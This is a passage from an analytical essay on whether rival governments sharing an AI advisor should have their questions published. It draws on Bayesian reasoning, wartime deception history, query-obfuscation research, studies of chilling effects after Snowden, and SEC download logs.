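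Maxar could settle part of the question by identifying the buyers and the customers they were buying for. An investigator could then check what else those customers had ordered. A mapping company that bought pictures of fifty valleys would be much less suspicious than a new customer that bought only pictures of Pahalgam. The exact areas and resolution would show whether the images were suitable for planning an attack on foot. To judge the February peak, the investigator would also need several years of orders for many places, including peaks that were not followed by an attack. Even then, proving that the attackers had the images would require evidence from the attackers themselves.

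### Why a good test would mostly raise false alarms

The advisor's log would pose the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose, using invented figures, that members hold 100,000 question sessions with the advisor in a year, and that 10 of those sessions are part of hostile plans. Suppose also that a very good test flags 90% of the hostile sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent ones.

Suppose 10 of 100,000 sessions are hostile, and a screening method flags 9 of them along with 1% of the other 99,990, or about 1,000. Someone who investigated the flagged sessions would find a hostile plan in about 1 of every 112. In terms of Bayes' rule, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 90, but the prior odds that a session is hostile are 1 to 9,999.

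For half of the alarms to be real, the test would have to flag only about 1 in 11,000 innocent sessions. Alternatively, the reader could check the flagged sessions against something independent, such as satellite pictures of ships loading. If this second test had the same error rates as the first, it would leave about 8 real alarms and 10 false ones. Rereading the same questions would help much less, because whatever made an innocent session look hostile the first time would probably do so again.

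Even the first test would help decide where to look. It would reduce 100,000 sessions to about 1,000, or three alarms a day, which a staff could look into, and it would keep nearly all the hostile ones. The danger is that a government would act on an alarm before anybody had checked it, for example by putting its forces on alert, which its rival would notice.

Nobody would know the test's real error rates. A member could estimate the false alarm rate by running the test on its own past questions, because it knows why it asked them. Estimating the share of hostile plans the test catches would be much harder, because there are so few known examples, and a figure such as 90% would be a guess.

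Small errors in a reader's assumptions matter just as much when the reader studies one member closely. In the blockade example, two questions from Member A, about B's fuel and about clearing sea mines, raised the probability of a blockade from 2% to 73%. That calculation used a 0.01 probability that a routine planner would ask about mines. If the true figure is 0.05, perhaps because A's navy regularly trains for mine clearance, the probability of a blockade falls to about 51%, and that of routine planning rises from 11% to 38%.

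The base rate matters even more. The table shows the results if only 0.2% of governments in A's position are preparing a blockade and the share doing routine planning is correspondingly larger.

| Blockades before any question | Blockade probability if 1% of routine planners ask about mines | Blockade probability if 5% do |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 73% | 51% |
| 0.2% | 21% | 9% |

Two analysts could agree on everything A had asked and still reach conclusions at opposite ends of this table if they disagreed about how governments usually behave. Reading the questions more carefully would not settle that disagreement.

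### Which mistakes could a better reader avoid?

Some questions come from curiosity or habit, and a better reader could probably discount many of these. It could learn that one office asks about every new weapon, or that questions about earthquakes follow earthquakes in the news. The advisor could do this for thousands of officials at once. But it might also discount too much. Wilkinson knew that the Japanese collected every scrap of information, which helped him explain away a request that differed from the rest. A better reader would have compared it with Tokyo's earlier questions about the same harbour and noticed that the five areas were new.

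Readers also see what they expect. On 27 November Washington warned Kimmel that Japan might be about to attack the Philippines, the Thai or Malay coast or Borneo, and many officers were watching for an attack there. On the evening of 6 December an intelligence officer brought General Short an FBI transcript of a telephone call in which somebody in Japan had asked a Honolulu resident about aircraft flights, searchlights and the number of ships in Pearl Harbor. Short and his intelligence chief suggested that the officer was perhaps "too intelligence conscious".

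Readers can reasonably use their expectations to judge how probable a plan is, since a base rate is an expectation. The mistake is to count those expectations again when judging how well a question fits the plan. Readers can reduce this error by writing down how likely each question would be under each explanation before they see the log, or by giving the questions to a second analyst who doesn't know which member is under suspicion. An AI could follow such a procedure more consistently than a tired person, but it could also have biases, which would affect every member's reading if they all used the same AI.

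The similarity between defensive and offensive questions is harder to deal with, though the rest of the log sometimes helps. A member worried about a blockade will probably go on to ask about stockpiles and alternative ports, while one planning a blockade will ask about patrol routes. A better reader would notice these differences sooner and pick up subtler ones. But where an attacker and a defender would ask the same things, the likelihood ratio is 1, and no reader can tell from the questions which one is asking. The reader would need other evidence, such as where the ships are.

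Military staffs routinely plan for contingencies, which sets the firmest limit on a reader's accuracy. A reader can correctly infer that a plan exists and still be wrong about whether anybody will carry it out. Better reading could help estimate how far preparations have gone, but it can't reveal a decision that nobody has made. When the Army translated the harbour request in October 1941, Japan's leaders were still negotiating with the United States. In November Tokyo gave its diplomats until the 25th to reach an agreement, then extended the deadline to the 29th. The government made its final decision for war on 1 December, when the carriers were already at sea but could still have turned back.

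## Can askers disguise their questions or plant false ones?

Tokyo didn't try to disguise its question about the wharves in Pearl Harbor, presumably because it trusted its codes. A member that knew its rivals were reading the advisor's log would be more careful. It could hide a real interest or fake one it didn't have. Hiding is usually easier, because it only has to leave readers unsure what the member wants, while faking has to make them believe something false.

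### Hiding an interest

The simplest disguise is a more general question. Instead of asking whether one bridge can carry 65 tonnes in March, a member could ask for the load limits of all the bridges on the river. Anyone who reads the question learns less about the member, but the answer may leave out how spring floods affect that bridge.

*PromptPET* (Yang et al., 2026) measured this trade-off on 2,182 real questions that people had asked chatbots. Software on the user's side disguised the sensitive details in each question before it reached GPT-4.1, which answered it and also played the part of a company building an advertising profile of the user. The privacy score measures how much the disguise changed that profile, and the usefulness score measures how much of the original answer remained. Both range from 0 to 1.

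| Disguise | Example | Privacy | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A 35-year-old with depression asks for a therapist in Mountain View | 0.21 | 0.90 |
| Delete a detail | The age becomes a blank | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Generalise it | "Depression" becomes "health" | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Swap it for another | "Mountain View" becomes "Palo Alto" | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Add a decoy question | The user asks for a dentist as well | 0.77 | 0.76 |

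Generalising gave users much more privacy but made the answers over a quarter less useful. Deleting the details that mattered most to a question reduced usefulness about four times as much as deleting those that mattered least. This is a problem for a member, because it would most like to hide the details its decision depends on.

The decoy question did best on both scores, but its privacy score overstates how much it hides. The request for a therapist is still there in full, and the profile has changed largely because it now includes dentistry. Yang and colleagues also studied only single questions, and set aside the possibility that somebody might compare a user's questions over time, as anyone reading a member's log would.

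A member could also split a question into parts. Instead of asking how long Member B's fuel would last, Member A could ask how much fuel B stores, how much it produces and how much it burns in a day, then calculate the answer itself. An oil trader might ask any of these, so each is weak evidence of a blockade, but together they are stronger evidence. In the earlier example, a blockade planner was ten times as likely as a routine planner to ask the whole question. If a blockade planner were only 2.15 times as likely to ask each of the three parts, and the parts were independent given the plan, the combined ratio for a reader who saw all three would also be about ten.

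Splitting a question works better if different offices ask the parts months apart, but a government that needs an answer soon can't wait that long. The member's own staff must also combine the answers. They can do that when it takes only a division, but a member would go to the advisor mainly with problems its staff can't solve. Careful wording may interfere less with getting a useful answer. In the MosaicLeaks experiments, an agent trained for privacy leaked far less and still solved nearly as many tasks.

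Asking through somebody else hides the asker but not the question. Web users can do this with Tor, a network that relays a search so that the search engine can't see who sent it. *On the effectiveness of Anonymizing Networks for Web Search Privacy* (Peddinti and Saxena, 2011) examines how well such networks work. Tor has many users to hide among, while the advisor might have nine or ten members. If A had an ally ask the fuel question, the ally would learn what A was trying to hide from everyone. B might also conclude that the ally was planning the blockade, which the ally would probably resent.

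### How much do cover questions hide?

A cover question is one a member asks to hide or misrepresent its real interest. Suppose a member has one real interest, and someone reading the question log thinks it equally likely to be any of 50 topics. The reader's uncertainty is log₂ 50, or 5.64 bits. If the member asks only about its real topic, the question log leaks all 5.64 bits.

Now suppose the member also asks about four other topics chosen at random. The reader sees five topics and can't tell which is real, so log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, of uncertainty remain. The reader has still learned 3.32 bits, because the log has narrowed 50 topics to five.

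| Cover topics | Topics left for the reader | Bits leaked | Questions to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5.64 | 1× |
| 1 | 2 | 4.64 | 2× |
| 4 | 5 | 3.32 | 5× |
| 9 | 10 | 2.32 | 10× |
| 24 | 25 | 1.00 | 25× |
| 49 | 50 | 0 | 50× |

Each further bit of protection doubles the work. The last column also holds only if the member treats every topic alike. If it asks one question about each of five topics and then twenty follow-ups about only one of them, the reader can see which topic is real, and the leak is 5.64 bits again. Every cover topic therefore needs equally deep and convincing follow-ups, so staff have to spend as long on each fake topic as on the real one. Under a quota, the member would use four-fifths of its questions on subjects it doesn't care about.

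The member also has to keep the same cover topics for as long as the real interest lasts. If it picked another four at random the next month, there would be a 70% chance that the real topic was the only one to appear in both months.

Random topics are poor cover if the reader already has suspicions. Suppose B already thinks A is ten times as likely to be interested in B's harbours as in any one of the four cover topics. After seeing questions on all five, B will still put the chance that the harbours are A's real interest at 10 in 14, or 71%. A would do better with cover topics that B finds equally believable, such as four other countries' harbours, though this might alarm those countries too.

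### Telling real questions from automatic ones

Ordinary web users have had software for planting false searches since 2006, when TrackMeNot, a free Firefox extension, began sending automatic searches alongside the user's own. It took phrases from news feeds and from the results of the user's real searches, so the decoys came to resemble the real searches over time.

Peddinti and Saxena, in *On the Privacy of Web Search Based on Query Obfuscation*, tested whether a search engine could tell a person's real searches from the automatic ones TrackMeNot sends. They took the searches of 60 people from logs that AOL had released, and replayed a month of them with TrackMeNot running. Then they trained standard classification programs on each person's previous two months of searches and on a week of TrackMeNot's output. The programs picked out 49% of the real searches on average, and mistook only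 0.02% of the automatic ones for real. For a few people they found every real search, and for others fewer than one in ten. In a test on three users, programs trained on somebody else's history found no real searches. Anyone trying to pick out an asker's real questions therefore needs that person's past questions, which a log would supply.

Peddinti and Saxena also varied the rate of decoys for one user, and the best program found 56% of the real searches at every rate. They concluded that sending more decoys may not help, but their figures leave this uncertain. At ten decoys a minute, the program accepted 0.06% of them as real. That would be about 260 decoys a month, when most AOL users made fewer than 100 searches in three months. The program would have found most of the real searches, but mixed in with a larger number of decoys. A member with a quota couldn't send that many, since ten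 a minute comes to more than 400,000 cover questions a month.

*TrackMeNot-so-good-after-all* (2012) separated out some of the real searches by a different method, grouping searches with related meanings. *TrackMeNot* (2011), a proposal for redesigning the tool, includes the more modest aim of hiding which searches within a topic are real, while the search engine can still learn the user's broad topics. A member might settle for that. Everyone would know that it was interested in straits, but not which strait, so the log would reveal a priority but hide a planned move.

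Language models can now write much better decoys than TrackMeNot could. In *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025) had an AI observer guess a user's request from the websites that the user's research agent visited. An AI judge scored the guesses at 0.415 out of 1. When the agent also worked on one decoy request about a related subject, the score fell to 0.190. Five decoys lowered it only slightly further, to 0.175. Shuffling the real and decoy visits together was meant to strengthen the defence, but it raised the score with one decoy to 0.285. Jeong and colleagues call this kind of protection "meaningful but incomplete".

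*Illusion* (2026) found similar diminishing returns on a different problem, hiding which AI agents in a team work together. Adding three fake links between agents cut an observer's accuracy by 30%, and adding three more, for about the same extra overhead, cut it by a further 16%. The fakes still gave some protection when the observer tried to filter them out. So good decoys are harder to remove than TrackMeNot's were, though nobody has tested them against a reader much more capable than people, or one with years of a government's questions to compare.

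### Fetching the same pages whatever the task

An asker can also hide a choice by fetching all the options and choosing among them in private. Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, designed a defence of this kind for AI agents that read the web, where outsiders can learn about a user's private task from the pages an agent requests. When the agent reaches a page, it fetches everything the page links to, whatever its task. It stores the copies on its own machine and chooses among them there. If it needs a page it hasn't stored, it requests that page in a batch with others picked at random, in random order.

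The defence reduced an observer's F1 score for reconstructing the concepts in users' queries from 0.89 to 0.39. Four existing defences each lowered the score by at most 0.03.

The observer still found 91% of the real concepts, compared with 92% before, but the share of its guesses that were right fell from 87% to 29%. Each true concept now came with two or three false ones, roughly as if the user had added two or three cover topics. The agent fetched 4.3 times as many pages, but its use of the AI model and its running time rose by about 30%, because pages are quick to fetch and the agent didn't have to analyze most of them.

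Members could copy this by having the advisor send all of them the same reports every month, say on every country's fuel reserves. A could then read the pages on B in private, without leaving any sign of its interest in the log. But this would only work if the reports covered what A wanted to know, and A's follow-up questions would be just as revealing as before. B would also have good reason to object to every member getting a monthly report on its fuel reserves.

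### Britain's false requests to Sweden

In the spring of 1944, Britain used requests to suggest an interest it didn't have. The Allies were about to invade Normandy and wanted Germany to keep troops in Norway. A deception plan called Fortitude North simulated an army in Scotland preparing to attack Norway. British planners doubted that dummy equipment and false radio traffic would be enough, so they added a diplomatic deception called Operation Graffham.

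The plan was to ask neutral Sweden for things Britain would need if it were about to invade neighboring Norway, and to let the news reach Germany. The planners' list included reconnaissance flights over Sweden, the use of repair facilities at Swedish airfields, and talks about moving equipment across the country after a German withdrawal. They dropped some items and presented the others in stages. Britain was already pressing Sweden to stop selling ball bearings to Germany, so the false requests arrived among real ones.

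In March the British minister in Stockholm, Victor Mallet, went to London for instructions, and a double agent told the Germans that important negotiations were starting. Mallet put two of the requests to the Swedish foreign ministry in April. Sweden refused the flights but agreed to the transport talks. A British colonel then spent two weeks in Sweden and made a show of meeting the head of its air force in secret. A pro-German police chief had their conversations recorded and sent to Germany. The British government also bought Norwegian securities, as an investor might if they expected Norway to be free soon.

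The results were poor. The head of the air force became convinced that an invasion of Norway was coming but kept this to himself. Other senior Swedes thought that any landing there would be a diversion. Nobody seems to have noticed the purchase of securities.

Historians disagree about whether the wider deception worked any better. Mary Barbier's history of Fortitude judges its effect to have been minimal, according to the bookseller Akademibokhandeln, and HistoryNet cites her book to explain its own growing doubts about the traditional story. On the other side, Sexton's *Phantoms of the North* (1983) covers British threats to Norway from 1941 to 1944 and notes that the Germans reinforced. Historians in Narvik go further in Science Norway's *Hitler was likely tricked into building 300 coastal forts*, which also credits British deception with keeping more than 100,000 German soldiers in Norway.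 But most of those forts and soldiers were there before Graffham began, so even if the Narvik historians are right, a few requests to Sweden in 1944 can't explain much of the German buildup.

### When would readers believe a false question?

A false question persuades a reader only if someone without the real interest would be unlikely to ask it. Most questions fail this test because they take little effort to ask. A government that wants to look as if it is planning a blockade can ask about sea mines as easily as one that is planning it.

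A question is more believable if readers can see that the asker gave up something valuable to ask it. Britain spent money on Norwegian securities as a bluff and gained nothing, because nobody was watching for the purchases. Under a quota, each false question uses up a real one, and a year of detailed follow-ups would take up the time of people with other work to do. But the sacrifice has to be more than a bluffer would accept, and a government trying to draw attention away from a real invasion would accept a great deal.

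A false question can also be convincing because it fits other evidence. Hitler was already worried about Norway, and the requests to Sweden matched the radio traffic from Scotland and the double agents' reports. Senior Swedes expected the main landing elsewhere and interpreted the same requests to fit that belief. If A asked the advisor about mining B's harbours while satellites showed A's minelayers in dock, B would have reason to doubt the questions.

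The British could also tell from German messages which lies were working, and revise the others. *Operation Fortitude* (Tavares, 2001) calls this a "closed loop". A member planting questions would normally have no such check, but publishing the questions might provide one. If A asked about B's harbours and B promptly asked the advisor how to clear mines, A would know that B had believed the planted question. B might also be alarmed enough to attack first.

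Once readers expect bluffs, they will also learn less from real questions. In the earlier example, a question about clearing sea mines by itself raised the probability of a blockade from 2% to 36%, because only 1% of routine planners and 2% of sanctions planners would ask it. Suppose one in ten of the planners in those two groups who would not otherwise ask it now do so as a bluff. About 11% of routine planners and 12% of sanctions planners would then ask it, and the question would raise the probability of a blockade only to about 5%.

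Other members' bluffs would help hide a government that really was planning a blockade, even if it asked no cover questions itself. The bluffers would gain less as bluffing spread, because a reader who sees only a 5% chance of a blockade isn't very frightened, so bluffing would probably level off before the log became useless. It would also hurt members that wanted rivals to believe their questions. A government that feared a first strike, as Moscow may have in 1983, and asked how to survive one would find it harder to convince anyone that it was afraid.

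## What do people stop asking when others can see their questions?

Cover questions take work, and readers may see through them. A member can avoid both problems by not asking, but then it goes without the answer. Some of the best evidence on how often people make that choice dates from June 2013, when newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden had taken from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The documents described PRISM, a programme for collecting data from Google, Microsoft and other companies. The surveillance was years old, but few people had understood its scale, so researchers could compare what people looked up before and after they found out.

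### Searches after the Snowden disclosures

*Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2015) uses weekly Google search data for 282 terms in the United States and its ten largest trading partners. Nearly half the terms came from a list the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. Others were potentially embarrassing terms suggested by a group of young professionals, and the rest were among the year's most popular searches. The official list included harmless words such as "agriculture", so almost 6,000 online workers each rated one term for how likely it was to get someone into trouble with the government or with a friend.

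After the disclosures, searches for terms with an above-average risk of trouble with the government fell by about 2 points relative to searches for other terms, on an index that averaged 13. Marthews and Tucker describe this as a fall of roughly 10%. The drop was larger in the United States (3.3 points) than in the other countries (1.9). Searches for terms that might cause trouble with a friend fell by about half a point in the other countries but not in the United States.

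The same analysis, repeated for the same June date in 2012, showed no such fall, so an ordinary summer dip is an unlikely explanation. The result also held after accounting for the amount of news coverage. But the disclosures reached all eleven countries at once, which left no unaffected country for comparison. Google's index also measures a term's share of searches, and that share can fall because people search more for other things.

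StatsChat (2014), a New Zealand statistics blog, raised a more serious objection to an earlier version of the study: other categories of search term had fallen by a similar amount. If so, fear of the government may not have been the cause. The fall in searches for terms that might cause trouble with a friend raises the same doubt, since few people would have expected the NSA to tell their friends what they searched for. The estimates have also varied. Wittes (2014), in *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*, published a summary by Tucker that put the American fall in government-sensitive searches at about 5%.

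Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, used Wikipedia's published data on actual page views to track 48 articles matching terrorism keywords on the Homeland Security list, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". The articles received over 81 million views in 32 months. He fitted separate trends to the months before and after June 2013. Views fell immediately and the long-term trend also changed, which suggests that people stayed away for more than a few weeks. Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016), a summary from the research group where Penney was a fellow, reports that views fell by nearly 30%, and by more for the topics that people rated most private.

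News events also affect how many people read about terrorism. The Boston Marathon bombing, less than two months before Snowden's disclosures, may have raised traffic, which would make the later fall look bigger. Penney examined how war affected the figures and used other articles as comparison groups, but these can't fully show what people would have read without the disclosures. In a later article, *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online*, he acknowledged that significant gaps remained in the evidence for chilling effects.

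Some evidence suggests that people who think they are being watched often don't change their behavior. Keller's *The Chilling Effect Is Real* cites a 2007 survey of Muslim Americans in which 70.7% believed the government was monitoring them, but 89.1% reported no change in what they did online. People may not notice or admit such changes, but one would expect a group with unusually good reason to worry to report more of them.

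The disclosures probably did put some people off, but the size of the effect is hard to estimate. Even after the overall fall of nearly 30% on Wikipedia, about 70% of the reading continued. Some of the missing searches may also have moved elsewhere. Marthews and Tucker report that daily users of the anonymising network Tor rose from under 1 million to over 5 million in 2013, before settling at 2 to 3 million. Tor has a tiny number of users compared with Google, but sensitive searches are also a tiny share of all Google searches.

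A government would probably hold back more questions than a Wikipedia reader, because it would have more to lose and, under question-only publication, would know for certain that its rivals could read its questions. But the effect could also be smaller, because a member might have nowhere else to get an answer as good as the advisor's, while a Wikipedia reader can easily do without an article about dirty bombs.

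### What people keep from chatbots

Chatbot users often reveal a great deal even though they doubt it will stay private. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), a survey experiment with 300 American ChatGPT users, 82% considered their conversations sensitive, and participants on average disagreed that their chats would stay private. Yet according to DuckDuckGo's *The AI Privacy Problem* (2026), 32% of the people it surveyed had told a chatbot something they kept from people close to them, and only 25% knew that a court could demand their chats. DuckDuckGo sells privacy products, so it has an interest in such findings, but courts do cite chatbot transcripts. A Washington Post review, which appeared in the Daily Herald as *Your boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations*, found a dozen such cases in two years.

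People become more careful when they have a particular reader in mind. In *Don't Look, But I Know You Do*, Song, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied South Koreans who shared one AI account with family, friends, colleagues or strangers, and could usually open each other's chats. These accounts resemble, on a small scale, a shared advisor with an open log. They surveyed 245 people and interviewed 36, of whom 30 admitted to looking at other people's conversations.

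Interviewees described avoiding personal subjects, writing more formally and deleting chats afterwards. Some kept a separate free account for private questions. One man asked the AI whether his girlfriend was at fault in an argument, and she saw the question and objected. A few people preferred to share with strangers because friends made them more self-conscious. Members of a shared advisor would mostly be in the opposite position, since the readers they knew best would include their rivals.

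Visibility also encouraged some questions. One woman polished the English in her requests because colleagues might see them, and others left useful prompts for people to copy. A published log would presumably attract some questions asked mainly so that others would see them, such as a government's question about how to reduce child poverty.

Song and colleagues relied on self-reports from an unrepresentative sample, so they can't say how many questions went unasked. A randomised experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025) measured how often people took an AI's advice, though not how often they asked for it. Almog hired 450 American freelancers to categorise images with AI recommendations. An evaluator would help decide who got more work at double the pay. Some workers knew that the evaluator would see only their accuracy, while others knew that the evaluator would also see how often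 they had changed an answer to match the AI's.

Workers switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases when their use of it was private and in 26.2% when it was visible. Their accuracy was also lower when it was visible, at 76.4% compared with 79.1%. They were afraid of seeming to lack confidence in their own judgement, even though they knew the evaluator had been told to consider only their likely accuracy. The fear had some basis, because when Almog later asked returning workers to rate one another, they penalised three extra uses of the AI's advice slightly more than one wrong answer.

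The evaluator saw only how often people had followed the AI, not the images or the advice. So publishing only the number of questions from each ministry might still deter some officials from asking. An official might also drop a question that would help the country, to avoid looking ignorant.

### Asking dealers for a price

Professional investors face this problem whenever they make a large trade. Many bonds don't trade on a central exchange, so an investor asks several dealers for a price by sending them a request for quotes. All of the dealers then learn that somebody wants to trade, including those who don't get the business.

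Baldauf and Mollner (2024), in *Competition and Information Leakage*, built a model of what happens next. Suppose a pension fund wants to buy a large block of bonds:

1. The fund asks several dealers for a price. Each extra dealer increases competition, and may happen to have the bonds and want to sell them.
2. One dealer wins. If it doesn't already hold the bonds, it has to buy them in the market.
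3. The losing dealers know that this purchase is coming. They can buy first and push up the price, which is known as front-running.
4. All the dealers can foresee this when they make their offers, so they ask for more, and the fund ends up paying for the leak.

The invented costs below, in thousands of dollars, show why the fund might stop at three dealers.

| Dealers asked | Cost of weak competition | Cost of leakage | Total |
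|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 0 | 12.0 |
| 2 | 6.0 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 6.0 | 8.4 |

In the model, the fund also does best to hide whether it is buying or selling, which it can do by asking each dealer for both a buying and a selling price. Baldauf and Mollner note that real institutional investors typically limit the number of dealers they contact and often ask for both prices. This fits the model but doesn't show how much leakage costs them, because investors might also contact few dealers to save effort or maintain old relationships.

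A rival reading the advisor's log would be like a losing dealer, since it would learn what the asker wanted without supplying anything. But the fund can choose how many dealers to tell, while a member under question-only publication would have to tell everyone or not ask. The comparison with a two-sided quote is closer. A member could ask both how to close a strait and how to keep it open, and readers would learn that it was interested in the strait but not which side it expected to be on.

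### When it helps to be seen learning

Economists distinguish between open information gathering, in which rivals can see that a competitor has become better informed, and secret information gathering, in which they can't. The difference matters even if rivals never see the information itself. In *Secret information acquisition in Cournot markets*, Hauk and Hurkens (2001) compared the two in a market where each firm decides how much to produce and the price depends on total output. They found that firms gather less information when they do it in secret, so firms must benefit when rivals can see that they are better informed.

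An invented example shows why. Two firms can produce a good at no cost. Demand is equally likely to be weak or strong. The price is 6 minus total output if demand is weak and 18 minus total output if demand is strong. Firm 2 already knows which it will be, and Firm 1 can pay to find out.

| What Firm 1 does | Firm 1's output (weak, strong) | Firm 2's output (weak, strong) | Firm 1's average profit |
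|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't find out | 4, 4 | 1, 7 | 16 |
| Finds out in secret | 2.5, 5.5 | 1, 7 | 18.25 |
| Finds out openly | 2, 6 | 2, 6 | 20 |

If Firm 2 thinks Firm 1 is uninformed, it produces 7 when demand is strong, because it expects Firm 1 not to raise its output. If it knows Firm 1 is informed, it expects Firm 1 to produce more, so it produces only 6. This leaves Firm 1 more of the market when the market is most valuable. Learning the level of demand is therefore worth 4 to Firm 1 if Firm 2 can see that it has done so, but only 2.25 if Firm 2 can't see this and assumes Firm 1 is uninformed. If the information cost 3, Firm 1 would buy it only if Firm 2 could see the purchase.

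So being seen to learn helps when it makes a rival back off, and this might work for a government too. In the earlier example, Member A valued a successful blockade of Member B at 10 and a failed one at −20, so A would try it only if it thought the chance of success was above two-thirds. Suppose A knows that B is short of fuel and puts the chance at 80%. B then publicly asks the advisor how to make its fuel last longer. A can be fairly sure that B got a good answer, because the advisor is so capable. If A's estimate falls to 50%, it won't try the blockade.

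But suppose A had thought B had plenty of fuel and had initially put the chance at 50%. A would learn from the same question that B was worried. If A's estimate then rose to 80%, B's question would have encouraged the blockade B was trying to survive. Being seen to ask helps B if A already knows about the weakness and doubts that B can fix it, but hurts B if A learns of the weakness from the question.

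### The defensive question nobody asks

Suppose B would gain 10 from an answer about how to protect its fuel supply, but lose 15 if others learned of the weakness. B would ask in confidence. It would not ask in public, where it would lose 5 overall, so its fuel supply would stay as vulnerable as before and no other member would learn anything. If a confidential log might leak, B would still ask as long as it thought the chance of a leak was below two-thirds, since 15 × ⅔ = 10. If everybody already knew about the weakness, B might lose only 2 from exposure and would ask even in public.

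Members would first stop asking questions where exposure would hurt them more than the advisor's answer would help, compared with what they could find out elsewhere. Some of these questions would be minor, such as a basic one that would embarrass a ministry and that its own staff could answer with a little effort. More seriously, members would stop asking about weaknesses that rivals don't know of and that take years to fix, because rivals who saw the question would have years to exploit the weakness. Members would also stop asking about moves that depend on surprise, which would be a benefit if the move was an attack. They would probably still ask about an epidemic already under way, since they would need the answer badly and everyone would know why they were asking.

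Small members would lose more than large ones. A large member could take its sensitive questions to its own AI, as some of the South Koreans did with their separate accounts, and lose only the difference in quality between that system and the advisor. A small member without a good AI of its own would have to either reveal a weakness by asking about it or go without the advisor's help.

Readers would also learn less from the log. In the earlier example, 30% of governments planning a blockade would ask about clearing sea mines, and hardly any others would. If publication stopped four-fifths of the planners who would have asked, only 6% of planners would still ask, while other governments, with less to hide, would ask as often as before.

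| | Confidential log that a rival reads | Published log |
|---|---|---|
| Blockade planners who ask about mines | 30% | 6% |
| Chance of a blockade if the question appears | 36% | 10% |
| Chance of a blockade if it doesn't | 1.4% | 1.9% |

Before seeing the log, the reader put the chance of a blockade at 2%. Finding the question in the published log raises that estimate much less than it did when the log was private, and not finding it hardly lowers the estimate, because a government planning a blockade would now nearly always avoid asking.

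How strongly a question about mines suggests a planned blockade depends on who stops asking it. Routine planners need the answer less and might not want to alarm anybody, so they could be even more likely than blockade planners to stop. The question would then be stronger evidence of a planned blockade than before, but 94% of blockade planners still wouldn't ask it.

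## Where have institutions published questions, and where have they kept them secret?

Several institutions already take questions from people with competing interests, and they have made very different choices about what to release.

| Whose questions | Can outsiders see them? | Can they see who asked? | Who gets the answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors downloading US company filings | Yes, after a delay | Only through a partly masked address | Everyone |
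| People requesting US government records | Yes, in the agencies' logs | Usually | The requester, and anyone who makes the same request |
| Companies bidding for public contracts | Their competitors can | Usually not | All the bidders |
| Legislators asking for an audit | Usually | Usually | Usually everyone |
| Legislators asking for confidential research | No | No | The legislator who asked |
| Lawyers testing a chatbot for a lawsuit | Usually not | Not applicable | The lawyers |

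The second row comes closest to question-only publication, and the fifth comes closest to an advisor with a confidential log.

### Investors' downloads

Companies listed on American stock exchanges file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and anyone can download them from its EDGAR website. The site logs which computer fetched which document and when. A download is much like a question, because it shows what somebody wanted to know about a company. The SEC began publishing these logs after researchers asked for them in 2013, according to the University of Notre Dame.

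To protect users, the SEC replaced the last part of their IP addresses, which identify internet connections, with a three-letter code. But each code always stood for the same number, and there were only 256 possible numbers. Chen, Cohen and colleagues (2018), in *IQ from IP*, worked out the codes using a visitor log from a busy private website. When addresses that began the same way appeared in both logs, they could infer from the private one which number a code probably stood for. They matched 236 of the 256 codes by counting these overlaps and the rest by elimination. They then used a commercial directory of internet addresses to identify 779 investment institutions.

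The SEC's masking might have worked against a reader with no other records to consult. But rival members, like Chen and colleagues, would have plenty of other records to compare with an anonymous log.

Chen and colleagues concentrated on filings in which executives and directors report trades in their own company's shares. An institution that looked at one of these filings in one quarter was about 41 percentage points more likely to look at another from the same company in the next quarter, against a usual chance of about 5%. Institutions' interests were therefore very stable and easy to read from the log.

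The institutions' trades were harder to predict. When the executives an institution had checked on were buying, the chance that it would add to its own holding rose from 51% to about 59%, which is useful to a trader but far from certain. Shares that institutions bought after checking on executives who were buying outperformed the institutions' other purchases by about 3% a quarter.

*The Proprietary Cost of Disclosure* similarly found that viewing a rival's holdings made an investment company significantly more likely to copy the rival's trades.

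The SEC released the logs after a delay of about six months. Almost half of the trades that copied an executive's trade came within 30 days, so most had been made before anyone outside the SEC could see the downloads. The delay did much less to hide which companies an institution followed, because it was probably still following them when the logs came out.

Some downloads exposed other people's secrets. In the United States, an activist investor who buys more than 5% of a company and wants to change how it is run must announce this, and until recently had ten days to do so. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Shining a Light on Strategically Leaked Plans of Activist Investors* (2020), by Ryan Flugum and two other finance professors, describes investment firms that began downloading a target's filings during those ten days after ignoring the company for the previous 50. The professors counted a firm as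 suspicious if it did this in at least two campaigns by the same activist. They infer that the activists had tipped these firms off to win their votes. In campaigns with a suspicious firm, trading in the target was heavier before the announcement, and its shares returned 2.5 to 2.9% more in the ten days afterwards.

This resembles Member A's question about Member B's second tunnel, from which B learned that A had a source. The inference is plausible, but so many investors read so many filings that some would match two campaigns by chance or because they favour the same kind of company as the activist. The professors don't claim that the leaks caused the higher returns.

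Companies can also adapt when investors and officials read about them. In 2006 a new accounting rule made American companies disclose more about tax positions that the authorities might reject. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) then increased its downloads of annual reports from just over 5,000 in 2006 to 45,000 in 2010, according to *CFO*. Researchers identified the agency's downloads from masked addresses without its help. Their paper, *IRS Attention* (Bozanic, Hoopes and colleagues, 2017), found that companies wrote longer and more detailed tax notes when they thought the IRS wasn't relying on them. The effect was clearest after the IRS began collecting similar information privately, when companies significantly increased what they told the public.

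The companies may have guessed that the agency was interested without seeing any log. A member that saw rivals asking about its fuel reserves would know for certain that they were interested, and could stop publishing its fuel statistics. Publishing questions might therefore make public information slightly worse, including the information the advisor uses.

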